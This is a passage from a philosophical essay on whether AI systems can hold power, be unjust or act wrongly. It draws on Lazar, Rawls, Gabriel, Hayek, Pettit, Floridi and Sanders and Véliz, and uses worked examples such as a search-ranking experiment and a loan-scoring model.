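This demanding kind of goal-directedness gives "could do otherwise" a workable meaning, which is that the system had several actions available, compared them by their likely results, and would have taken another if the comparison had come out differently. A chess program that searches through possible moves meets this condition. A hurricane doesn't, and neither does the loan-scoring model, which only estimates a probability before the bank's cut-off determines the decision. Chatbots are harder to classify. Dung thinks the best way to predict a sufficiently complex language model is to attribute to it the goal of predicting text accurately, but that gives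 it a goal only in the minimal sense. Whether a chatbot compares the results of different answers depends on how it works inside, and may vary between chatbots.

The chess program shows why Lazar can ask for less than sentience or moral agency. It compares moves but, as far as anyone knows, doesn't enjoy winning, and it doesn't understand that cheating is wrong. A similar program that chose which of several towns would get a hospital could affect thousands of people by making the same sort of comparison. Someone might object that weighing alternatives is not choosing unless the chooser is conscious. Dung acknowledges that it is controversial whether a being could act for reasons, in the full sense, without consciousness. If the objection is right, the hospital program has no power of its own, but whoever put it in charge still has power over the towns.

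Dung also rates systems on efficacy, the ability to affect the world without anyone else's help. A language model that only produces text scores very low, because a person has to read the text and act on it. It could still have power over people, just as an adviser who never leaves his study can have great power over a king. Lazar's route to power through beliefs and desires always depends on what other people do. Connecting a chatbot to tools that let it send messages or make payments would raise its efficacy and give it more routes to power.

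Another of Dung's dimensions is autonomy. He holds that a system that relies on learning is more autonomous than one whose designer built its behaviour in, because the designer still largely controls what the second system does. Lazar makes a similar connection, but learning and freedom from control don't always go together. The bank's model learned its patterns from data, and the bank can still switch it off. A simple computer worm learns nothing and only follows its author's instructions, yet once it has spread across thousands of machines, its author may be unable to stop it.

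### Whether artefacts can have power at all

Many people would say that machines cannot have power over people. The philosopher Joseph Pitt argues in *"Guns Don't Kill, People Kill"* (2014) that technology is neutral. He holds that values belong to people, who show them in their choices, and that things like bridges make no choices. He challenges anyone who disagrees to point to the value in a bridge's plans. If he is right, only the people who design, own and use a thing have power over others, however much damage the thing does.

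Langdon Winner had argued the opposite in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980). His most famous example is a set of low bridges over the parkways of Long Island. According to the story, Robert Moses, the official who built them, made them too low for buses in order to keep poor and Black New Yorkers, who depended on public transport, away from the public park at Jones Beach. If so, the bridges would have kept those people out long after Moses left office, without anyone having to give an order.

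The story is probably wrong about the bridges' effect. Bernward Joerges replied in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?* (1999) that the parkway rules banned buses anyway and that other roads led to the beach. So taller bridges would not have let the buses through. By Dahl's test, the low bridges made no difference to who reached the beach by parkway, so M was zero, as it is for the man on the corner who commands drivers to keep to the right.

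But Winner also gave the example of steps and narrow doors that keep wheelchair users out of buildings, which he blamed on long neglect more than on anybody's plan. Unlike the bridges, the steps make a difference, since a ramp in the same place would let people in. Pitt could accept this and answer that the power belongs to the building's owners, who could install a ramp. Lazar's conditions support that answer, because a flight of steps can't do otherwise. Pitt's position is weaker where no owner can direct or stop the thing, as with the escaped worm. He can trace the damage back to the person who released the worm, but releasing it doesn't in itself give that person power over what it does afterwards.

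Some theorists, among them Sally Haslanger by Lazar's account, go further than Winner and say that a social structure can have power over people. A social structure is roughly a network of roles, incentives, norms and shared beliefs that reliably leads to certain outcomes for certain people, whoever fills the roles. In the town with the cash wages, for example, the employer's way of paying and the lenders' reliance on credit records together keep the townspeople from borrowing, although nobody arranged the combination and no one person could undo it. If a manager had barred the same people from borrowing, everyone would say that the manager had power over them.

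Lazar admits that he can't settle this dispute, and that the word "power" fits both cases. He still prefers to reserve it for agents, because other concepts, such as the distribution of opportunities, can describe what structures do to people, but no other concept describes the relation between someone who has power and someone subject to it. This argument is about which vocabulary is more useful, and that depends on the question being asked. People who want to know whom to petition or remove from office need Lazar's concept, because they can't petition a structure. Haslanger's concept is more helpful for explaining why the same group keeps losing out under one lender after another. On her view, an AI system could be part of what has power over people even if it were not an agent at all.

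### Measuring power without finding a mind

These disputes are about who or what has the power. Researchers can measure how much power there is without resolving them. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed a measure for firms that run algorithmic systems, such as video platforms. Performative power is, roughly, the largest average change in people's behaviour or circumstances that a firm could cause by changing its algorithm. They define it as

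$$P = \sup_{f \in F} \; \frac{1}{|U|} \sum_{u \in U} \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{dist}\big(z(u),\, z_f(u)\big)\big]$$

U is a set of people, such as a platform's viewers, and F is the set of changes the firm could make. z(u) is what person u does now, such as how many minutes she spends on a certain kind of video, and z_f(u) is what she would do if the firm made change f. The function dist measures how far apart the two are, and 𝔼 averages over chance. Dividing the sum by |U|, the number of people, gives the average effect of one change, and "sup" is the largest such average among all the changes the firm could make.

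In an invented example, four people use a video site that could reorder its recommendations in two ways. The table gives the minutes of political video each person would watch per day.

| Viewer | Now | Reordering A | Reordering B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 30 | 12 |
| Ben | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Cara | 30 | 30 | 26 |
| Dev | 0 | 10 | 6 |

Reordering A changes the four viewers' time by 20, 10, 0 and 10 minutes, an average of 10. Reordering B changes it by 2, 0, 4 and 6, an average of 3. If these are the only changes the site could make, its performative power over political viewing is the larger average, 10 minutes a day. Average viewing rises by only 5 minutes under reordering A, because Ben watches less while Ana and Dev watch more, but performative power counts the size of each change and ignores its direction. So a chatbot that moved equal numbers of voters left and right would have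 considerable performative power over votes and no influence on who won. Studying elections therefore also calls for a measure that includes direction, like Dahl's.

Because P is the largest average, measuring the effect of any single change gives an investigator a minimum for the firm's power. Hardt and colleagues point out that she doesn't need to know what the firm is trying to achieve or whether it succeeds. She also doesn't need to know whether the algorithm understands anything. The set F of available changes is the formula's counterpart to Lazar's "could do otherwise", but P doesn't depend on how anyone or anything chooses among those changes. Hardt and colleagues ascribe the power to the firm, which is reasonable as long as the firm decides which change to make.

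A firm without performative power can only predict people as they are, while a firm with some can also steer them toward behaviour that is easier to predict or more profitable, for instance by recommending addictive videos. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, compare this to the difference in economics between sellers who must accept the market price and sellers who can set it. They give the example of a traffic forecast that changes the traffic because millions of drivers follow it. If a competing service took some of the drivers, each forecast would change the traffic less. In a simple economic model, a monopoly has the most performative power, the ability to personalize increases it, and two firms that offer perfect substitutes have none. Real services are rarely perfect substitutes, so competition probably reduces this power without removing it.

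### An experiment on online search

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, were the first to apply the measure in an experiment of their own. They started from a competition case in which the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion in 2017 for moving rival price-comparison services down Google's search results while showing Google's own service in prominent boxes. They wanted to know how much a search engine can redirect people by rearranging a page.

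The researchers had no access to Google's algorithm, so they wrote a Chrome extension called Powermeter that rearranged the results on the user's own screen. At each new search, the extension chose at random between leaving the page alone and making one of six changes, such as swapping the first two ordinary results or hiding the advertisements. The process took about 40 milliseconds, too little for people to notice. Anyone who repeated a search saw the same arrangement. The extension recorded the position of each click but not the search terms or the sites visited. The researchers discarded each person's first four days of data, in case people behaved differently because they had just joined a study.

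Between September 2023 and January 2024, 85 people took part, and 45,625 of their clicks were usable. Nearly 99 per cent of these were on Google. The top result normally got 43 per cent of clicks. When the extension moved it down one place, it got 24 per cent. When it was moved down two places, its share was 27 percentage points below normal. In every arrangement, the first result got the most clicks on average. Quality also mattered, since Google's own first choice got more clicks at the top than other results did when they took its place.

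The effects were larger in combination. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues looked at the 3.2 per cent of searches where Google displayed a shopping box. The top result got 66 per cent fewer clicks when it was moved to second place on a page with boxes and advertisements than when it stayed first on a page without them. They estimated that Google could redirect about 30 per cent of a price-comparison site's traffic with small changes to the page, if the site got 80 per cent of its referrals from Google and 70 per cent of those came while it ranked first or second. The 70 per cent is an assumption, but the 80 per cent is close to a figure in the Commission's decision.

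The exact numbers may be off, because the researchers recruited people they knew and trusted, who may not search as other people do. The roughly 600 searches on Bing are also too few to support more than a guess about that engine. But the Commission had reported a similar loss in Britain for a result that moved down two places, which suggests that the main effect is not limited to this group. The experiment is good evidence that Google has power over which websites people visit, and so over the businesses that depend on those visits. It measured only clicks, so researchers need other experiments to find out how far a system can change what people believe.

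## When power has to be justified to the people under it

If an online shop loses most of its visitors because a search engine rearranged its results page, the shop's owner can ask the search company what gave it the right to do that. According to the justification claim, the owner deserves an answer, and so do people whose loans, bail or news depend on an AI system. Some critics reply that only what people do can be just or unjust, so there may be nothing to answer for. Others think that good results are enough justification.

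### Why people call institutions unjust

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls made the basic structure of society the first subject of justice. By this he meant the way a society's main institutions, such as its constitution, property law and economy, fit together and distribute rights, duties and advantages. He started there because these institutions affect people profoundly from birth. In a country that has no public schools and lets only landowners vote, a child of landless parents will probably stay poor, even if every official she meets is polite and follows the rules. Most people would call this unjust without having to believe that a voting law feels anything or means her harm.

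In *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Iason Gabriel, a researcher at DeepMind, argues that Rawls's principles apply to some AI systems, even though by Gabriel's count Rawls mentioned technology only three times in *A Theory of Justice*. Gabriel says that institutions consist of people and technical systems working together, and that AI now changes how many of them work, including courts and welfare offices. He also cites the legal scholar Frank Pasquale, who points out that a low credit score can help cause the default it predicts, whereas an engineer can study a bridge without changing it. A lender charges a borrower more because her score is low, and the higher payments make her more likely to default.

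Gabriel finds two grounds in Rawls for holding a practice to principles of justice, and thinks systems like these meet both. One is having a "profound and pervasive impact" on people's chances in life. The other is helping to maintain what Rawls called background justice. People can make one fair bargain after another and still become so unequal that the poorest have to accept whatever the rich offer. Taxes and public services help prevent this. Gabriel thinks programs that allocate credit, insurance and welfare now do part of the same job, and that they could make inequality worse over time if nobody designs them with justice in mind.

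He therefore concludes that whoever deploys such a system must justify it with reasons that people of different moral beliefs could accept. A company's private goals are not enough. The developers should test the system beforehand and explain in ordinary language how well it performs. The system must also respect basic liberties and help give people of similar ability similar prospects, which may take more than ignoring race or class in its decisions.

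Rawls's difference principle is the most demanding part. It permits inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off as much as possible. The following invented figures show yearly household incomes in a region under four lending arrangements.

| Arrangement | Poorest fifth, average | All households, average |
|---|---|---|
| Loan officers | $14,000 | $30,000 |
| Model A | $13,500 | $33,000 |
| Model B | $14,300 | $32,000 |
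| Model C | $15,000 | $31,000 |

Someone who cared only about total income would choose model A. Gabriel would rule it out because it leaves the poorest worse off than they were under the loan officers. Model B makes them better off but does not satisfy the full principle, since model C would do more for them.

Rawls meant the principle for the basic structure as a whole, so a defender of model A could suggest taxing the gains and sending the money to the poorest households. Gabriel replies that redistribution afterwards can't repair everything, especially people's self-respect. In the town with the cash wages, a cheque might replace the money a driver used to earn with his van without giving him back the work.

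*Developing a Philosophical Framework for Fair Machine Learning* (2022) makes a more general complaint about researchers who borrow Rawls's ideas to define fair algorithms. Rawls designed his principles for the basic structure, not for individual actions, and he described his account as an ideal theory, which makes it a poor guide to regulating present conditions. The point about individual actions is a good objection to applying the difference principle to a single program in isolation. It is weaker against Gabriel, who applies the principles only to systems that have become part of major institutions and admits that the case for extending them further is inconclusive. The point about ideal theory is harder for him to answer. The difference principle favours model C, but it doesn't settle how much money one small bank should accept losing by switching first if every other lender uses model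 A.

Later work also uses parts of Rawls's theory that don't require comparing incomes. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) draws on his protection of equal basic liberties to argue that efficiency cannot justify AI practices that undermine basic rights.

### Hayek's objection

The economist Friedrich Hayek thought that much of this talk was meaningless. In *The Mirage of Social Justice* (1976), he argued that, strictly speaking, only human conduct can be just or unjust. The economics website Econlib illustrates his view with the death of the playwright Ödön von Horváth, who was killed by a falling branch on the Champs-Élysées during a thunderstorm. His death was terrible, but it was not an injustice because no person caused it.

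Hayek said the same about the distribution of income in a free market. Millions of people buy and sell for their own reasons, and the result is what he called an order that comes from the action of many people but not from human design (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Friedrich Hayek*). In his view, anyone who calls the result unjust is imagining a distributor that doesn't exist. *The Mantle of Justice* reports that he considered "social justice" nonsense, like "a moral stone", rather than a mistake.

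Hayek allowed exceptions. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Mind the Economy/Justice 84* explains that he would call an allocation just or unjust if an identifiable agent, such as a planner, had deliberately chosen it. He also thought the words made sense when someone was responsible for allowing a state of affairs to come about. In a sentence that Mises Wire quotes in part, he wrote that a state of affairs nobody can change "may be good or bad", though not just or unjust. So he does not dispute the evaluation claim. He objects to the justification claim, because if nobody chose or allowed an outcome, there is nobody to justify it.

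Like Hayek, Rawls did not think nature could be unjust. He wrote in *A Theory of Justice* that the natural distribution of talents is neither just nor unjust, and neither is the fact that people are born into a particular social position. Justice depends on how institutions deal with such facts. The two disagreed about markets, but less than it appears. Hayek remarked in the preface to his own book that their differences seemed more verbal than substantial. Both judged the rules under which people trade rather than how much each person should have. But Rawls held that rules can be unjust because they predictably leave some people far behind.

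### Whether anyone designed a trained model

A trained model is partly designed. The people who build a loan-scoring model choose its objective, such as predicting repayment, and the past loans it will learn from. An automatic procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, perhaps millions of them, until its predictions fit those loans. Nobody decides how heavily a short credit history should count against an applicant, and nobody planned the combination of cash wages and thin credit records that led to the refusals in the town. In these respects, the model looks a lot like one of Hayek's undesigned orders.

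But a bank commissioned the model for a purpose, and the bank can change it. Lazar (2024), in *Governing the Algorithmic City*, makes a similar point about systems that connect people online, such as search engines and social networks, which "do not spring up from the ground like mushrooms". A language or a custom changes slowly, through the choices of many people, whereas Mark Zuckerberg could decide to have Facebook's News Feed show less divisive political content. Lazar concludes that people can criticize such systems more directly than they can criticize social structures, because someone can act on the criticism.

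By Hayek's test, the bank's pattern of refusals was bad but not unjust while nobody knew about it or could reasonably have foreseen it. Once the bank finds out and keeps the model anyway, it is allowing the pattern to continue, so the pattern can be judged just or unjust. The decision to refuse people without giving them reasons or an appeal was human conduct, so the test applied to it from the first day. Rawls's remark supports a similar conclusion. Thin records are a fact about people in the town, but the bank chooses how to deal with that fact, and its choice to let a thin record settle whether someone can borrow can be just or unjust.

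Hayek's objection is more convincing when many lenders are involved. Suppose twenty banks each buy a different model, each refuses a few people in the town for defensible reasons, and between them they refuse nearly everyone. No bank chose this result, and none could end it alone. Rawls's idea of background justice fits this case well, since it concerns the combined effect of many separate choices. Legislators could, for example, require lenders to accept rent receipts as evidence. Hayek might answer that legislators owe the town general rules that apply equally to everyone, not a particular result. So people who accept Hayek's view of markets have reason not to call the combined result of many such systems unjust, even though each system was designed, but they can still call it bad.

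### Lazar's objections to power

Rawls and Gabriel mostly consider what people end up with. Lazar asks what could be wrong with one party having power over others, apart from how it uses that power. He finds three objections, each based on a different value.

The objection from freedom is that a person under someone else's power risks wrongful interference, even if none has happened yet. If a seller's income depends on one shopping site, the site could move her to the tenth page of results at any time. The objection from social equality is that power puts people in a hierarchy. If the site can ruin the seller and she can do nothing in return, they are not dealing as equals, even if she is treated well. Collective self-determination means that people together shape the terms on which they live. If a few executives set those terms for millions of users, the users aren't governing themselves,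 even if they like the result.

Lazar calls these objections presumptive, meaning that they count against any power over people but may have an answer. A full answer has to meet three standards, which he labels "what", "how" and "who". The power must serve justified ends. Those who hold it must follow proper procedures, which for governments include treating like cases alike, giving people reasons, hearing their challenges and removing officials who persistently misuse their position. They must also have the authority to hold it, which Lazar thinks must come from the community under the power, through democratic procedures.

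Besides improving decisions, the procedures give the seller some power over the site. If she can force it to explain her ranking and correct a mistake, the relation between them is no longer entirely one-sided. Secrecy matters for the same reason. In another paper, summarized in MINT Lab's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation*, Lazar argues that people must be able to know about and challenge the power that governs them, and that opaque software may make this impossible.

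A decision can meet two of the standards and fail the third. Facebook set up an Oversight Board to review its decisions about what users may post. Lazar thinks the board's rulings often seem reasonable and its procedures often seem impeccable, but it has its position only because Facebook decided to create it. He makes a similar complaint about Apple and Google, which decided during the COVID-19 pandemic how to balance privacy against public health in contact-tracing apps on their phones. He thinks that decision belonged to public health authorities, whether or not the companies struck the right balance.

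Lazar argues that questions of authority can arise even when nobody gives orders and enforces them, as states do. He imagines an online city called Pre-Emptopolis, where people spend most of their lives. Its software makes forbidden actions impossible, so nobody can steal or send a forbidden message. The city needs no police or punishments, and nobody has to obey anything because nobody can disobey. Its residents could still reasonably ask who gave the designers the right to decide what they can do.

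### A chatbot that answers voters accurately

Suppose most voters in a country ask the same chatbot about the candidates, and all its answers are true. It may seem that nobody has anything to complain about.

Accuracy helps the chatbot meet the standard of justified ends but doesn't guarantee that it will. When a voter asks which party would do more about housing, the chatbot could truthfully discuss rents, mortgage rates or building on farmland, and each topic may favour a different party. It can't mention everything, so it has to select. But if it selects sensibly and people end up voting more in line with their own views, its power serves a good end.

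The standard for procedures is harder to meet. A chatbot writes a new answer each time and might describe the same candidate differently to a farmer and a student, neither of whom sees the other's answer. If the answers keep leaving out the candidate's main achievement, she may never find out. She would need a way to see what voters typically read about her and someone to decide on her complaint before election day, both of which the company could provide.

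It can't give itself authority in the same way. Employees chose the rules that shape political answers, without any say from voters. But an unelected newspaper editor also chooses what voters read, and most people would be alarmed if she needed government authorization. If the chatbot fails Lazar's standard, the free press seems to fail it as well.

Lazar can reply that he applies the standards for procedures and authority most strictly to governing, which means settling, applying and enforcing the rules of a community or institution. He does think that chatbots govern their users, but refusing to draw a celebrity fits that description better than answering a question about housing does. The chatbot differs from the newspaper mainly because so many voters rely on it and each answer is private, whereas rival papers can attack an editor's choices because everyone can read them.

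Gabriel offers a way to respect both concerns. Rawls did not count the media as part of the basic structure, but he thought justice requires a society to organize them so that citizens' political liberties have fair value. Voters could therefore have their legislature set terms for any chatbot that very many of them consult, without letting officials approve its answers. For example, the legislature could require the developer to publish the chatbot's rules for political answers. A chatbot with a few hundred users would hardly need such terms.

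### Whether good results are enough

A consequentialist might object that if the chatbot makes elections better, the power over voters needs no further justification.

Lazar replies that good results don't remove the objections. Voters are still at risk if nothing forces the company to keep answering fairly, and they have no say in what counts as fair if the company alone decides. In an emergency, good results may matter enough to override these objections. But a company has no excuse for overriding them when it could reasonably address them, for instance by accepting review.

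The consequentialist can accept much of this, because risk is a matter of consequences too. Companies change hands, and Lazar himself mentions that Twitter's new leadership in 2022 showed how quickly intentions can change. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an honest chatbot adds 100 units of value to an election, that a slanted one does 600 units of damage, and that without outside review there is a one in ten chance that a new owner will slant it. The expected value is

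0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 600 = 30

Now suppose that review makes the honest chatbot slower and less useful, so that it adds only 80 units, but lowers the chance of slanting to one in a hundred:

0.99 × 80 − 0.01 × 600 = 73.2

A consequentialist will choose review. She can also judge procedures by their effects, as global consequentialists do, and count living under someone's unchecked power as bad for a person in itself.

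The consequentialist and Lazar still disagree, because she is willing to trade one harm against another. The company might, for example, secretly steer voters away from a party that would abolish elections. A consequentialist who counts subjection as a harm would compare these voters' subjection with the much greater subjection they would suffer if the party won, and she might approve. Once she had counted every harm, she would think the voters had no further complaint. Lazar could agree that the emergency justifies the steering, but he would say that the voters still have a complaint against the company, and that the company should give up the power as soon as it can.

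The case for the justification claim depends on whether people believe that such complaints can remain even when the results are good, and many do. A woman whose husband manages all her money well may still resent that he never asked her. If she is right to resent it, doing people good is not always enough to justify power over them. The consequentialist can reply that her resentment is reasonable because arrangements like this usually turn out badly. In ordinary cases the two sides will recommend much the same safeguards, so a company can't use consequentialism to excuse its refusal to explain its system.

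### Whether a system without a will can dominate anyone

Philip Pettit, who helped name global consequentialism, is also a leading defender of republican freedom. On this view, a slave whose kind master never interferes is still unfree, because the master could interfere whenever he liked. Pettit calls this domination. One party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere in the other's choices at will and with impunity.

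Sparks and Jayaram (2022), in *Rule by Automation*, argue that automated systems can't dominate anyone because they have no wills or intentions. For Pettit, a dominator must be an agent who can interfere intentionally, a condition that separates domination from bad luck and bad weather. Sparks and Jayaram conclude that governments could make people freer by automating some decisions. People may feel that they have to humour a police officer who has wide discretion to search anyone he finds reasonably suspicious, but they don't have to humour a program.

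They admit that a program may only carry out the will of the people behind it. Their example is a bank whose loan algorithm serves the bankers' interests and whose customers can't contest its decisions. They think that for automation to reduce domination, citizens' representatives should control the system, people should be able to challenge its results, and it should consider only factors everyone can accept as relevant. The loan-scoring model in the town meets none of these conditions. It moved discretion from the loan officers to the head office, where applicants can't see or question it.

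Hamilton argues in *Digital Domination* (2025) that people are already dominated by algorithms as well as by the companies behind them. He points out that executives can change what billions of people see without answering to them, and that users can't easily escape by closing their accounts, because they still live under politicians whom other users helped to elect. These are good examples of domination by companies, but his case for domination by algorithms is weaker. He describes a man who shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window so that advertisements won't spoil the surprise for his partner. The man does change his behaviour because of what the software might do, but Hamilton also accepts Pettit's condition that interference must be a more or less intentional attempt to worsen someone's choices. An advertisement that reveals the ring by accident doesn't meet that condition.

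Hamilton doesn't explain how something without a will could meet that condition. Other republicans reject the condition. Sparks and Jayaram describe the view of Dorothea Gädeke, who imagines an armed mugger in a park in a sexist society. He could overpower men as well as women, but the authorities would punish him effectively for attacking a man. In her view, the women are dominated because society gives them a lower standing, whether or not a mugger ever turns up. If Gädeke is right, a system that consistently gave one group a lower standing could be part of what dominates that group, even if nobody intended it and the system has no intentions.

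So the answer depends on whether domination requires a will. If it does, the dominators are the people who control the software. If unequal standing is enough, software can contribute to domination without having a will. The first view also leaves open what to say about more capable systems. Sparks and Jayaram hold that nobody can sensibly blame or resent an automated process, except a highly advanced AI with "something equivalent to a will", a possibility they set aside as remote. Their argument that programs can't dominate anyone would not cover such an AI either, because it assumes that automated systems have no wills.

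Lazar avoids the dispute by not relying on republican freedom. He thinks nobody could eliminate every possibility of arbitrary interference, and that the idea of domination combines several concerns that are clearer when kept apart. But Sparks and Jayaram, drawing on the philosopher Niko Kolodny, raise a difficulty for him too. They argue that an automated system can't be anyone's social superior, any more than dead legislators can. If so, the objection from equality applies to the people who control a system and not to the system. The objection from self-determination doesn't depend on there being a superior. A community that could no longer change the system that set its rules would not be governing itself, whether or not the system wanted anything.

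The usual republican remedy is to give people control over whoever has power over them. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) questions whether this would work with an AI system far more capable than the people checking it. An independent central bank is acceptable partly because legislators understand enough to monitor it and can change its mandate. Legislators might keep the legal right to overrule a much more capable AI system but be unable to tell which of its decisions to overrule.

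## Whether a system that feels nothing can act wrongly

A man with a heart condition asks a chatbot whether he can stop taking his tablets. It tells him he can, so he stops, and he dies. The answer was bad for him, and the people who control the chatbot may owe his family a justification. The wrongdoing claim is the further claim that the chatbot itself acted wrongly.

Many philosophers would reply that wrongdoing requires a kind of mind that programs lack. *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility* (Coeckelbergh, 2009) follows Kenneth Himma in summarizing the usual conditions. A moral agent must be able to choose its acts freely and must know right from wrong, both of which require consciousness. Coeckelbergh complains that nobody can check these conditions directly, even in other people. Floridi and Sanders tried to do without these conditions.

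### Agents at a level of abstraction

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Floridi and Sanders argue that whether something is an agent depends on the level of abstraction at which we describe it, meaning which of its features we choose to observe. A buyer might describe a car by its price and mileage, while a mechanic might describe it by the wear on its parts, and both descriptions can be accurate.

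At a given level, a system is an agent if it is interactive, autonomous and adaptable. It is interactive if it responds to a stimulus by changing its state, autonomous if it can also change its state without a stimulus, and adaptable if it can change the rules by which its state changes.

Floridi and Sanders cite the computer scientist Donald Michie, who in 1961 described a machine made of matchboxes that learned to play noughts and crosses. Each box stood for a position in the game and held coloured beads that stood for moves. An operator drew a bead at random to pick the machine's move, added beads of the same colour after a win and removed some after a loss. Over a few hundred games, someone who saw only the moves would see the machine change how it played, so at that level it is adaptable. It isn't adaptable at the level of someone who also watched the operator, because they would see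 a fixed rule for adding and removing beads.

The same goes for a chatbot. A user sees it adjust its answers during a conversation, while an engineer may see the same fixed internal numbers being applied to a growing text. The bank's loan-scoring model isn't adaptable unless we count regular retraining as part of the system. A hurricane changes as it crosses warm water, but the laws of physics that govern it stay the same.

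Lucas (2012), in *Levels of Abstraction and Morality*, objects that there are no natural levels of abstraction, and that the one Floridi and Sanders use for morality is too artificial and simple. Another reply, *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008), uses Floridi and Sanders's own levels to distinguish computers from human moral agents. If the method can support either side, the result depends on the choice of level, so Floridi and Sanders need a reason for preferring theirs.

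### H and W

In Floridi and Sanders's main example, two agents, H and W, look after a patient in hospital. Both register changes in her condition, can act without a prompt, and revise their procedures when treatments succeed or fail. H kills the patient and W cures her. One is a human and the other is a program, but the reader can't tell from the description which is which. Floridi and Sanders count both as moral agents because they define a moral agent as any agent that can cause moral good or evil by its actions.

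They then treat morality as a threshold on what people can observe. Suppose a program controls a patient's painkiller, and the hospital wants the concentration in her blood to stay below 20 units. The program is morally good, in their sense, if every dose keeps the concentration below 20, and evil if any dose does not. The test is easy to apply when the observations are numbers, but it is crude. A program that reached 20.1 units once in ten thousand doses would be evil, and so would one that reached 40 every night. The threshold also needs a justification from outside the program. In this case, the hospital chose 20 because higher concentrations can stop people breathing.

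Floridi and Sanders answer the objection that a program can't be guilty of anything by distinguishing accountability from responsibility. An agent is accountable for an outcome if it is the source of that outcome. It is responsible only if it also has the right intentional states, such as meaning to do what it did. They think programs, like dogs, can be moral agents without being responsible. When an artificial agent does evil, people can modify it, disconnect it or delete it without blaming it.

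However, the description of H leaves out why H acted. If H is the human, H may have given the fatal injection because the pharmacy mislabelled the bottle, or because H stood to inherit the patient's money. The patient's chart could look the same either way, so at Floridi and Sanders's level of abstraction the accident and the murder are the same act. They can reply that the two differ in responsibility. But then accountability only identifies the source of the death, and the remedies they propose would apply equally to a faulty pump.

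Véliz rejects the distinction, arguing that identifying something as a moral agent already means treating it as an appropriate target of praise or blame. Floridi and Sanders could answer that the nurse from the pharmacy case did the wrong thing without deserving blame, so perhaps a program can too. But the nurse can understand afterwards that she gave the wrong drug, and she would have deserved blame if she had read a correct label and ignored it. Her case doesn't show that something that can never deserve blame can do wrong. So Floridi and Sanders can call the chatbot that advised the heart patient a source of evil, but they have not shown that it acted wrongly in the ordinary sense.

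### Véliz's argument

Véliz's own argument can be set out in four premises and a conclusion:

1. Moral agents act for moral reasons.
2. Only something that values things can act for moral reasons.
3. Only something that feels can value things.
4. Algorithms do not feel.
5. So algorithms are not moral agents.

Premise (1) needs a small change, because wrongdoers often don't act for moral reasons. A driver who hits a cyclist while reading a text message isn't thinking about morality, but he is a moral agent because he could have responded to a moral reason and put the phone away. If (1) says instead that moral agents *can* act for moral reasons, it is hard to reject without going back to Floridi and Sanders's weaker definition.

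Véliz supports (2) with the example of a robot that offers to carry someone's heavy shopping. The robot behaves well, but in her view it is following an instruction, and the person's aching arms are not a reason for it because it doesn't care about them. Instructions can also be poor substitutes for reasons. A programmer might tell a robot never to make people cry, as a rough way of telling it not to hurt them, and the robot would then refuse to vaccinate children. The programmer can add an exception for vaccines, but there will be other cases that nobody thought of.

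She also writes that nobody can persuade an algorithm with good reasons, since people can only program it. This was true of the systems she had in mind in 2021, such as those that picked out poor people as customers for worthless college courses. It is less clearly true of a chatbot, which may withdraw a suggestion when a user explains who it would hurt. Véliz could reply that the chatbot has only learned which words usually follow such an explanation. The important question would then be whether responding to reasons in the right pattern is enough, or whether the reasons must also matter to the responder.

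Psychopaths are a useful test case. They can be highly intelligent and can report accurately what other people think is wrong, but they feel no remorse, guilt or sympathy. Following the philosopher Neil Levy, Véliz argues that they are not full moral agents, because they don't respond to moral reasons as moral reasons. If she is right, knowing the rules is not enough for full moral agency, which supports (2). Not everyone will agree, since courts convict psychopaths and many people blame them.

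The case supports (3) less, because psychopaths feel pleasure and pain and so show at most that sentience isn't sufficient for moral agency. Véliz accepts this and claims only that sentience is necessary. She cites evidence that psychopaths who tolerate more pain tend to be more callous, and suggests that a person needs some sensitivity to pain to have moral emotions. This is a plausible account of how concern for others develops in humans, but a correlation among people who all feel something can't establish that concern has no other source. Véliz also cites Levy on psychopaths, but according to Madva (2019), in *Equal Rights for Zombies?*, Levy thinks that felt experience is entirely unnecessary for moral responsibility, and that what matters is whether information is available to a person's various mental systems, so that she can deliberate and act on it.

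Véliz's main reason for (3) is that nobody can understand what it means to hurt someone without knowing what pain is like. If a woman asks a moral zombie to stop standing on her foot because it hurts, and the zombie steps off, Véliz doubts that it has responded to her reason. Véliz doesn't require people to have had the same pain. Someone who has never given birth can sympathize with a woman in labour, because he knows other kinds of pain.

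The argument is strongest for cruelty, but many wrongs have little to do with how anything feels. A trustee can steal from a client who never finds out, and an examiner can give two identical essays different marks. To understand what is wrong with the marks, one needs to see that the essays are the same and that students are entitled to equal treatment. Knowing what pain is like might not help. Véliz can answer that nobody would care about equal treatment without feelings of some kind. But then (3) depends on what caring is, and philosophers disagree about that. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar describe two theories of desire. On one, to want something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to happen. On the other, it is to be disposed to bring it about, which does not require feeling.

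Premise (4) may be false of some present or future systems, and if it is, Véliz's argument doesn't apply to them. On her view, they still wouldn't necessarily be moral agents, because moral agency requires more than feeling.

### Companies

Companies are a harder case for Véliz, because people often say that a company acted wrongly, yet nobody thinks a company has feelings beyond those of its staff. The obvious reply, that "the company did wrong" is short for "some people in it did wrong", is sometimes inaccurate. Christian List and Philip Pettit have drawn attention to a puzzle about group decisions that shows why. Suppose three directors are deciding whether to keep selling a car. They agree to sell it only if the brakes are safe and the test certificate is valid, and they vote on each point separately.

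| Director | Are the brakes safe? | Is the certificate valid? | Should we sell? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bea | Yes | No | No |
| Carl | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Both points pass by two votes to one, so under the agreed procedure the company sells the car. If the brakes fail, it is quite natural to say the company was wrong to sell it, even though two of the three directors thought it shouldn't.

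The example suggests that a thing without feelings of its own can do wrong. It doesn't show that wrongdoing is possible when nobody involved has feelings, since each vote came from a person who could imagine the crash and could have insisted on a different procedure. Véliz can say that the company responds to moral reasons only because its directors do. If a program ran the same procedure without directors, there would be nobody inside it to respond to moral reasons, though there would still be people around it.

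### Moral agency without experience

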